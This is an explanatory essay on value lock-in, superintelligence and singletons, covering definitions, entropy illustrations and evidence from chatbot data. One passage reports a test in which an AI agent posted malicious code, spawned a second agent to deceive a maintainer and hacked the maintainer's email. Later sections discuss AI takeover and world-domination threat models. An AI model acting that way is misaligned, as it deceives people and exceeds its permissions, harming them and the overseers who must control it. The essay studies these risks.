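# Value lock-in by a single superintelligent system, and the idea of a fragile world

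## Superintelligence, existential risk and macrostrategy

Value lock-in is a change after which the values that guide a civilisation are very unlikely to change again. The usual worry is that a single artificial intelligence (AI) system much more capable than people, or the few people who control it, might gain enough power to decide what goals the world pursues, and might then keep that power indefinitely. The idea of a fragile world is that many good features of the present one, such as the fact that nobody rules everybody else, are easy to lose and hard to restore. Writing on both ideas combines moral philosophy with forecasts about technology.

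### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all intellectual tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An AGI could do all of a tax lawyer's job, including reading the file, phoning the client, noticing that the client has left out a second house, and drafting the appeal. A system that drafted superb appeals but botched the phone call would not qualify. Definitions vary, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a somewhat less demanding one, under which an AGI need only outperform nine in ten skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

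A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that is far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, and a superintelligence would be about as far ahead of people in law, physics, persuasion and military planning. The definition includes groups because a million copies of one program with a common plan could do what a single giant system could do.

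In an interview with Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, the philosopher Toby Ord points to chimpanzees as a reason to expect power to follow from intelligence. Chimpanzees are clever, but they live at the mercy of humans, who got into that position through their ability to think, learn and cooperate rather than through strength. The analogy is imperfect because people design AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans or get to choose what humans would want.

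Alignment, the attempt to use that chance, means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher behind the method, spoke about its limits in Toronto in November 2026 alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two regard it as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for scoring well, which a model can do without having the goals its designers intended.

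Christiano's example was a UK AI Security Institute test of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The code's human maintainer stood in the way, so the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email. Its designers presumably did not intend any of this.

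The definition of alignment doesn't require the intended goals to be good. A misaligned superintelligence might impose goals that no human holds, while an aligned one might impose its owner's goals, and would be just the tool that a would-be world ruler needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence alongside takeover by AI itself, and they argue against the common view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment. This seems clearly right about lock-in, because successful alignment determines whose values a system serves but leaves open whether those values become permanent.

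### The intelligence explosion

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities caused by AI systems doing AI research. Suppose a laboratory employs a thousand researchers and then builds a system that can do their work. The laboratory runs a hundred thousand copies day and night. The copies find a better training method, and the laboratory uses it to train a system that is even better at research.

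MacAskill and Moorhouse use trends up to early 2025 to compare the growth of human and AI cognitive labour. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power used in the most notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, these trends increase the effective size of training runs more than tenfold a year. Improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer, add roughly another factor of three, by an informal estimate from Anthropic, bringing the total to more than thirtyfold. Developers are also accumulating the computing power to run more copies of each model. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the total cognitive labour of AI is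 growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a very small share of it, but once AI's share rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's pace.

The argument extrapolates trends that could slow down, and cognitive labour is only one input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large speed-up in mathematics and computer science, where thinking and simulation can achieve a lot, and a smaller one in drug development or particle physics, where progress has to wait for experiments. They still think a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade is likely.

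"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates rapid technological progress by replaying the twentieth century at ten times the speed. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been different and much riskier. Human thinking and parliamentary procedures would not speed up with the technology, so people would have very little time to make consequential choices, some of them hard to reverse. An intelligence explosion could therefore plausibly lead to lock-in even if nobody intended it. It might also let one project pull far ahead of its rivals, which is how some writers imagine the rise of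 a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

### Existential catastrophe

In the standard definition, from Ord, an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Losing most of that potential also qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* includes Ord's clarification that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or any species that may succeed ours.

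Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, then sorts these catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in. The first kind is extinction, a world without humans. The second is unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation. In the interview with Fitch, he describes a disaster that damages the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild, and people live as foragers from then on. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". His example is a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives that their descendants cannot escape either.

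Value lock-in is a form of unrecoverable dystopia. Extinction leaves nobody to hold values, and collapse leaves no civilisation to be guided by them. A world with locked-in values may still have cities, hospitals, a space programme and a large population, but it can no longer change course.

Locked-in values can also be decent or merely mediocre, however, and it would be odd to call a comfortable but limited future a dystopia. Whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much better it could have been, and on how much of that potential must be lost to count as "destruction". Ord's phrase "little or no value" suggests a very large share.

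It may also be hard to tell whether values have been locked in. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks highly likely to be permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of most of the future's value, people living just after the takeover cannot be certain that one has occurred, because the regime might still fall. Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value, under which the takeover qualifies if it destroys most of the value that one could reasonably have expected. Judging that values are or are not locked in similarly involves a forecast that could prove wrong.

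The third kind of catastrophe is more widely seen as bad than the first. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. On some "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, it is unclear how much is lost if future people never exist. Other philosophers give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, or think that animals would be better off without us. But Greaves says that people who hold these views are likely to agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover would be a catastrophe. Such a takeover would harm people in every generation that lived under it.

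### Longtermism and macrostrategy

Longtermism is the view that the long-term effects of our actions matter greatly, and that improving them is a key moral priority. The usual case for it is that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, that there could be enormously many of them, and that we can predictably improve their lives. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. They compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose biggest decisions, such as what to study, matter for reasons that have little to do with enjoyment at the time.

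Most of the doubt is about the word "predictably". Greaves herself gives the example of helping somebody across the road. Helping changes who meets whom, and so who is later born, which might lead to a totalitarian takeover a century later, but refusing to help might do so just as easily. If all our effects on the far future were this unpredictable, longtermism would give no practical guidance, so it needs cases where an effect is both foreseeable and lasting. Extinction is one, since it is hard to undo. Value lock-in would be another, which is a large part of why longtermists care about it.

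Macrostrategy is the study of which present choices most affect the long-term future. EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the *Media resources and contact information* on his website, Bostrom directed the institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and he now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* estimates that probably only dozens of people work full-time on the parts of the field relevant to AI. They study how an intelligence explosion might unfold, how to govern resources in space, or what a good future would be.

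In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares the value of ensuring humanity's survival with the value of improving the future if it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, should expect a future one tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points of probability to a future worth 10 per cent, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising the quality of the surviving futures to the maximum would gain 80 per cent times 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. The inputs are guesses, although MacAskill says they are close to his own views, and the low figure for quality assumes that later generations will not correct earlier mistakes. He also concedes that improving the future may be much harder than preventing disaster, and regards this as the strongest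 argument against his position. The calculation does show that most of the value at stake could remain undecided even if humanity survives.

Macrostrategists have trouble checking their work because, as 80,000 Hours admits, most of the AI systems and political situations they theorise about do not exist yet. Ord tells Fitch, in a related point, that people normally learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe allows no second trial. He also warns that if institutions act on the assumption that they must never fail, even once, they may overreach in trying to protect us and diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

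### Why the question is live in late 2026

In late 2026, people inside the leading AI companies are discussing loss of control as a problem for the next year or so. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. None of the models yet surpasses human intellect in virtually every field, so none is superintelligent. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and OpenAI that its new safety requirements could delay releases. Field quotes Christiano's warning from the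 same month of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In an interview from November 16 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and put the risk of takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These are his own judgements, but they are informed by experience leading alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at a US government institute, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In a survey ten years earlier, which Ord described to Fitch, machine-learning researchers on average gave an even chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061.

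The proposed responses raise the question of who would hold power. Some people who spoke to Mills would keep the most capable models inside the companies that built them. This might make misuse by outsiders less likely, but it would also leave the strongest systems under the control of very few people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They also praised competition, partly because it helps prevent concentration of power. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check that laboratories obey the limits, or what would happen to one that disobeyed. An authority able to stop every laboratory on Earth would itself need a great deal of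 power, and somebody's values would guide how it used that power.

Two questions follow. Could one set of values become permanent? And if it could, what should people protect now so that it does not?

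## What value lock-in means

Writers on lock-in disagree about what would count as permanent, and whether one set of values could become permanent depends partly on the answer. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass. People can shape the glass while it is hot, but at some point it may set, in a beautiful or an ugly form, or shatter. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes the passage and lists the idea that societies start out plastic and later become rigid among the book's contentious claims. Unlike cold glass, a civilisation consists of people, and perhaps machines, who could in principle decide to change it. Lock-in is hard to define mostly because it is unclear what it would mean for them to be unable to change it.

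### Three definitions

In *The precipice*, Ord describes lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change" (quoted in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, 2023). The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Value lock-in* similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". These definitions are close to the everyday meaning of the term and good enough for many purposes.

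"AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, avoids Ord's wording because it depends on who is able to do what. Suppose a council of AI systems governs a country, and its builders made the members dislike any amendment to the founding charter. The council has the legal power to amend the charter tomorrow. Ord's wording doesn't settle whether change is easy, since it would take a single meeting, or impossible, since the members will never want it.

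Finnveden and his co-authors therefore define lock-in by what one could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, when far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial chance. For values, they spell this out as "global value lock-in", which happens at a time if two things are true:

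1. Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
2. After that time, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

The uncertainty that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind is that of an extremely well-informed observer, who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. If it were our own uncertainty, a historian could lock in the future by publishing a newly discovered law of politics, since that would make the future more predictable to us. Nobody can consult such an observer, but imagining one separates our doubt about what the observer would forecast from the observer's own doubt about what will happen. Saying that an institution is "50 per cent likely to be very stable" then means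 that there is an even chance that the observer would be highly confident of its survival.

Value lock-in does not have to last forever. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues call lock-in permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also count shorter periods that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is, so a billion years of one value system before an encounter with aliens would qualify.

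MacAskill takes a further step in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He wants to answer people who think that the effects of anything we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will eventually wash out. To answer them he needs effects with three properties, which he calls persistent path-dependence:

- The effect could easily not have happened if history had gone differently.
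- It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the civilisation's life, assuming that life is long.
- It predictably changes how valuable we should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

The last condition excludes many trivial effects. If a coin toss decided whether a civilisation used seven-day or ten-day weeks for the next billion years, the effect would be accidental and extremely durable, but it would hardly change the expected value of the future.

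MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape, because some of the cases that worry him most involve powerful people who keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely, even though they could change their minds and then change society. He also sees problems with defining it as any state that very probably persists. A loose standard for persistence would include things that are not lock-in, and a strict one would exclude genuine cases. *AGI and Lock-in* has the best definition he knows of, but he points out that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no precise boundaries, so lock-in becomes just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He therefore treats path-dependence as the basic idea and lock-in as its extreme form.

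Lock-in seems to be a matter of degree, so it makes more sense to ask how much of the range of possible futures an event would remove than to ask whether the world is locked in yet.

### Hard cases

Applying the three definitions literally to some awkward examples shows where they differ.

| Case | Almost impossible to change | Uncertainty falls | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler who could change course but never will | No | Yes | Yes |
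| A society still open to argument that has finished reflecting | No | Yes, unless the result was predictable all along | Only if reflection could have ended elsewhere |
| A permanent boom-and-bust cycle | Yes, if nobody can stop it | Yes, for the cycle as a whole | Yes, if it was avoidable |
| Extinction | Yes | Yes, though not of values | Yes |
| Settlers dispersed beyond any coordination | Yes, for the dispersal | Yes, for the dispersal; values may stay open | Yes, if it changes the expected value of the future |
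| The US Constitution | No | Not so far | Possibly, depending on what happens with AI |

The ruler is the strongest counterexample to Ord's wording, although probably not to what he meant. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions from the group Formation Research, reports that he divides unrecoverable dystopias into three types. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world as it is, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people are misguided and want the world they have. They could presumably change it if they wanted to, so Ord must be counting their lack of desire as part of what makes change "almost impossible". On that reading, his definition is about how likely change is, which brings it close to his successors' definitions.

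The thoughtful society is a harder case for the later definitions. A civilisation might have debated ethics for ten thousand years and still be willing to listen to a new argument, but not have heard one for a long time. If any civilisation that reflected for so long would have reached the same conclusions, the well-informed observer could have predicted them from the start, and there was no lock-in. But if the conclusions depended on accidents, such as which philosopher lived longest, the civilisation meets the definition as fully as a rash dictatorship does. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a hasty decision to fix one's current best guess from a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already thought so much. This is a real weakness, because "locked in" sounds like a criticism and such a society may have done nothing wrong.

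A locked-in future can still change, as MacAskill illustrates with a boom-and-bust cycle. Suppose a civilisation alternates every century between austerity and excess, and will do so until the stars burn out. An observer might do no better than chance at predicting which phase it will be in after a million years, but could be almost certain that it will be in one of the two. Whether a feature is locked in therefore depends on how finely it is described, and anyone arguing that some future is "locked in" should specify the feature.

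Finnveden and colleagues give extinction as their first example of a lock-in event, though not of value lock-in. MacAskill doubts that extinction settles as much as people suppose. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth. He also puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. He offers these only as guesses, but if they are right, human extinction would leave the region empty only about a quarter of the time, and would mainly affect who occupies it.

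In their other example, independent groups send waves of settlers in different directions, which makes coordination between them permanently impossible. Each settlement might keep revising its values for a billion years, but the division would remain, and nobody could ever again impose one set of values on all of them. A world can become locked in by losing the ability to act together, as well as by coming under a single ruler.

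The US Constitution is the only case in the table about real people. MacAskill thinks the founders may have caused some of their values to last for an extremely long time. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and the United States became very powerful. If it also wins the race to superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, decisions from the eighteenth century will have shaped the far future. An observer in 1790 would still have been very uncertain about the values of powerful actors a million years later, and Americans have amended the document many times since. Any sharp fall in that uncertainty would come with the AI enforcement. MacAskill says that in this scenario the founders would have had a "predictably path-dependent effect", but "predictably" seems strained, because their lasting influence would have been accidental and nobody at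 the time could have foreseen it.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that ten value systems each have a 10 per cent chance of guiding all powerful actors in the long run. If an event then raises one system's chance to 91 per cent and lowers the other nine to 1 per cent each, uncertainty about which values will guide those actors has fallen.

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the probabilities *p*, measured in bits. Before the event, the entropy is 10 × 0.1 × log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, which is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options. Afterwards it is 0.91 × log₂(1/0.91) + 9 × 0.01 × log₂(100), which comes to 0.12 + 0.60, or 0.72 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 1.65 equally likely options.

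The result depends on how one counts the options. Suppose one tracks only whether the eventual winner prevails, and groups the other nine systems as "something else". The probabilities are then 10 and 90 per cent before the event, and 91 and 9 per cent after it. The entropy barely changes, from 0.47 to 0.44 bits, because a confident forecast that the system will lose has become a confident forecast that it will win. When the options are grouped this coarsely, entropy can stay almost the same even though the world's prospects have changed greatly.

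Entropy also does not measure whether the surviving values are good. If the ten systems are scored from 1 for the worst to 10 for the best, the expected score before the event is 5.5. It rises to 9.55 if the best system is the one that reaches 91 per cent, and falls to 1.45 if the worst does, but the entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases. The entropy would also be the same whether the system prevailed through a thousand years of open debate or through a coup, although most people would think that this difference matters a great deal.

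MacAskill prefers to talk about the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible futures differ in worth. He expects it to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance takes account of what is at stake, but in the illustration it falls from 8.25 to 2.65, or by about two thirds, whether the best or the worst system wins. Both measures show how much has been settled, but whether it was settled well has to be judged separately.

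### Drift, keyboards, regimes and procedures

Value drift is unplanned change in the values of a person, an AI system or an institution over time. A charity that began by feeding the hungry and now spends most of its effort on fundraising has probably drifted. Finnveden and colleagues think drift might affect AI too. Humans seem to store their values as a mix of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if AI systems do the same, new experiences could occasionally change what they want. Drift is the main natural obstacle to lock-in, but the two can coexist. Values can drift within a narrow range without leaving it, and a society can drift into values that it then keeps.

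*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes both problems in a single person. Bob doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. In the paper's toy model, he rates the first exposure at −100 and, by his new standards, every later one at +100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at the time, will therefore always convert him if there are more than two steps. A system that serves only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will show him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They examine eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and find that each either permits influence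 that seems wrong or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations.

Technological lock-in is an older idea from economics. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependency. Past choices often make some later options harder to take, and lock-in occurs when they put those options effectively out of reach. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people supposedly keep using because everyone else has learned it, although better layouts exist. A comment on *What is lock-in* disputes this example, citing a laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for cases of people sticking with an inferior product over time and found none. Technological lock-in concerns the means people use to get what they want. People stuck with a bad layout would like a better one but don't think switching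 is worth the effort, whereas people with locked-in values don't want different ones, so making it easier to switch would have no effect.

The survival of a regime is also different from value lock-in, although the two are easy to confuse. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" for a world in which key facts about society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, are fixed indefinitely. But one of these can change while the other stays fixed. Finnveden and colleagues mention the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, where the party stayed in power and new leaders altered what it stood for. Values can also outlive the state that first promoted them. MacAskill thinks that the persistence of values matters much more than that of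 any particular ruler or regime. For the far future this must be right, since what a civilisation does with its resources depends on what those in charge want. *What is lock-in* uses a much broader definition that counts any feature that stays stable for long enough. This makes the Great Wall of China a lock-in, and the paper's own survey then has to set such cases aside as irrelevant.

Finally, a society can lock in a procedure and leave the outcome open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An observer could then be sure that elections will take place in a million years without knowing who will win them. But the procedure also constrains the outcome, because somebody has to decide who can vote. A constitution that permanently fixed the electorate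 of 1790 would have left election results open but excluded enslaved people from every decision about slavery. MacAskill's definition of the values that might persist sensibly includes values that specify how they should be revised, because choosing a method of revision is itself a choice of values.

### An attempt to measure a weaker kind

Value lock-in by a superintelligent system is still hypothetical, but in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a weaker form that might already be happening. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on what people write and prefer. The models then influence their users, and developers train the next models on what those users write. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop entrenches whatever people already believe, until a population converges on false beliefs that evidence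 can hardly shift.

In one mathematical model of lock-in, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown quantity, and each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step. Everyone tells an AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. They therefore count their own opinion twice, become overconfident, and report that inflated confidence to the AI at the next step.

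Whether the error grows depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let *N* be the number of agents including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's reported confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each unit of the AI's confidence adds λ₂ units to each user's confidence, and λ₁λ₂ of those units return to the AI. With *N* − 1 users, a round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. New evidence soon has almost no effect, and the group settles on a wrong answer determined by its earliest errors. With 100 users and one AI, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

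The permanence in this result comes from the assumption that nobody in the model ever notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, as forces that work against lock-in, but they leave open how these would interact with the loop. They also note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group gets larger, so a chatbot with millions of users does not automatically cross the threshold.

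The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people who held opinions on a topic from Reddit's "Change My View" forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played a trusted authority, which secretly got its views by summarising theirs. In each round the agents consulted the authority and updated their beliefs. On all four topics the group ended up near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps, averaging close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9. The result held across eight runs. But the agents were copies of one model instructed to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence, so the simulation shows only that the loop can produce convergence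 when nothing opposes it.

Qiu and colleagues took their evidence about real people from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over twelve months. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, extracted about 5.4 million concepts, and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups nearer the root. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest group that contains two random concepts from users' messages. The larger that group usually is, the more diverse the messages are. Scores range from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. The main analysis uses only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

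The researchers tested whether diversity falls over time, and whether it falls faster once the website switches to a new version of GPT trained on more recent human data. The evidence for a general decline is mixed. For these value-laden concepts, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends are statistically significant. This may be partly because people moved certain tasks from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt that this accounts for such a large difference in value-laden topics.

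The evidence about new versions is better. Most outside influences on a trend change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, diversity bent downwards at all three switches with data. Other measures agree for two of the versions but are inconclusive for the last update of GPT-3.5-turbo, where one points upwards.

The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the effect was not just due to a changing mix of users. They controlled for each user's identity, language, the passage of time and other factors. Each additional version update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results are statistically significant (−0.106, p = 0.035, and −0.101, p = 0.030). If the scales are standardised, as the layout of the results suggests, those two coefficients mean a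 drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation per update. The result on the main measure falls just short of significance (p = 0.07). With six tests, a single result would usually need a p-value below about 0.008 to be convincing, and none of these comes close. The agreement in direction across all six is some evidence of an effect, but the measures come from overlapping data.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity drops when new versions arrive. Data on GPT-4 are missing for four months of the year. It is also unclear whether fewer concepts in people's messages means that they hold fewer values. Someone who finds that a chatbot is good at writing sermons but bad at discussing elections may stop asking it about elections without changing their political views.

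Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users and found that people's ways of talking to chatbots form early and then quickly stabilise. Part of the narrowing among heavy users could therefore be ordinary habit, with no change of belief. But they also found that these patterns respond to model updates, so habit may not explain everything. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found differences large enough to warn that WildChat results may not apply to the average user. Neither study repeats the test around version releases.

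*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a loop. It examined delusional conversations between people and chatbots, and found that people influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. These conversations are not typical, and the loop occurs within a single conversation, with no new model trained on the results.

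Qiu and colleagues suggest better experiments, in which companies randomise what their chatbots do or outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers people see. Such trials could establish whether the loop exists and how strong it is over months or perhaps years, but value lock-in concerns millions of years. A population that narrows its interests can widen them again after a new model, a war or a new generation arrives. The data also describe ordinary users, whereas global value lock-in depends on the values of powerful actors. A ruler whose values never changed could lock in a civilisation even while its people's conversations with chatbots grew more varied.

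## How one superintelligent system could gain control

A ruler could impose their values on the future only if they controlled the whole world, or at least had no rival strong enough to interfere. Nobody has come close to this. Even the British Empire at its largest held only about a quarter of the world's land, and it always had powerful competitors. People who think AI could change this usually imagine some kind of singleton, a single decision-maker with that degree of control.

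### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) takes the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations has neither power, since it cannot levy taxes or disarm a large member that defies it. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

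Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another over everybody else. Once enough people follow it, outsiders do better by joining, and the code could spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, the code and its followers together count as one agency. Advanced cultures that have all independently arrived at the same values also count as one agency.

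A singleton need not be an AI or a tyranny, and it could contain as many people with conflicting goals as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that only guarantees security, so that people hardly notice it from day to day. All these arrangements could solve problems that a world of independent powers fails to solve, such as arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, there is no healthier society outside it.

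A singleton that tried to lock in its values would have no foreign rivals to stop it. But a singleton could also leave its values open to change. A world republic, for example, could hold elections every four years and change its position on nearly everything. Lock-in could also happen without a singleton, if several powers each kept their own values indefinitely behind strong defences.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely than not. Part of his evidence is a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies. This evidence seems fairly weak. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. States have also often united out of fear of a common enemy, and the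 last two blocs on Earth would have no such enemy.

His argument from technology is stronger. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make central control easier, and a project with a large enough lead in AI could prevent others from catching up. He acknowledges that cryptography could have the opposite effect. The hypothesis is only that a singleton will emerge eventually, so somebody could accept it and still doubt that one will emerge from an intelligence explosion in the next few decades.

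### From a short lead to world domination

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson quotes the definition of a "decisive strategic advantage" from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The argument that the first superintelligence would lead to a singleton in this way has four premises:

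1. One project gets ahead of the others.
2. Its lead widens.
3. The lead gives it military or political control.
4. Whoever holds the lead chooses to use it.

If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 24 per cent.

Some project will presumably be first, so the first premise is about how far ahead it will be. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, note that the lead is likely to be smaller if there are many competing projects, because those projects fill in the gaps between successive levels of capability. The lead could be larger if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

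Whether the lead widens depends on the kind of growth. If two countries follow the same path three months apart, and output doubles every year, the leader's output will always be 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times the other's.

But growth might speed up as an economy gets bigger. With AGI, a country could spend its output on more workers, in the form of chips and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. A simple formula for such growth is output = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. If the follower's *T* comes 0.25 years after the leader's, the leader's output divided by the follower's is

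(*T* + 0.25 − *t*) / (*T* − *t*) = 1 + 0.25 / (*T* − *t*).

| Time left before the leader's *T* | Time the leader takes to double its output | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 6.5 weeks | 2 |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 9 days | 6 |
| 0.01 years (4 days) | 2 days | 26 |

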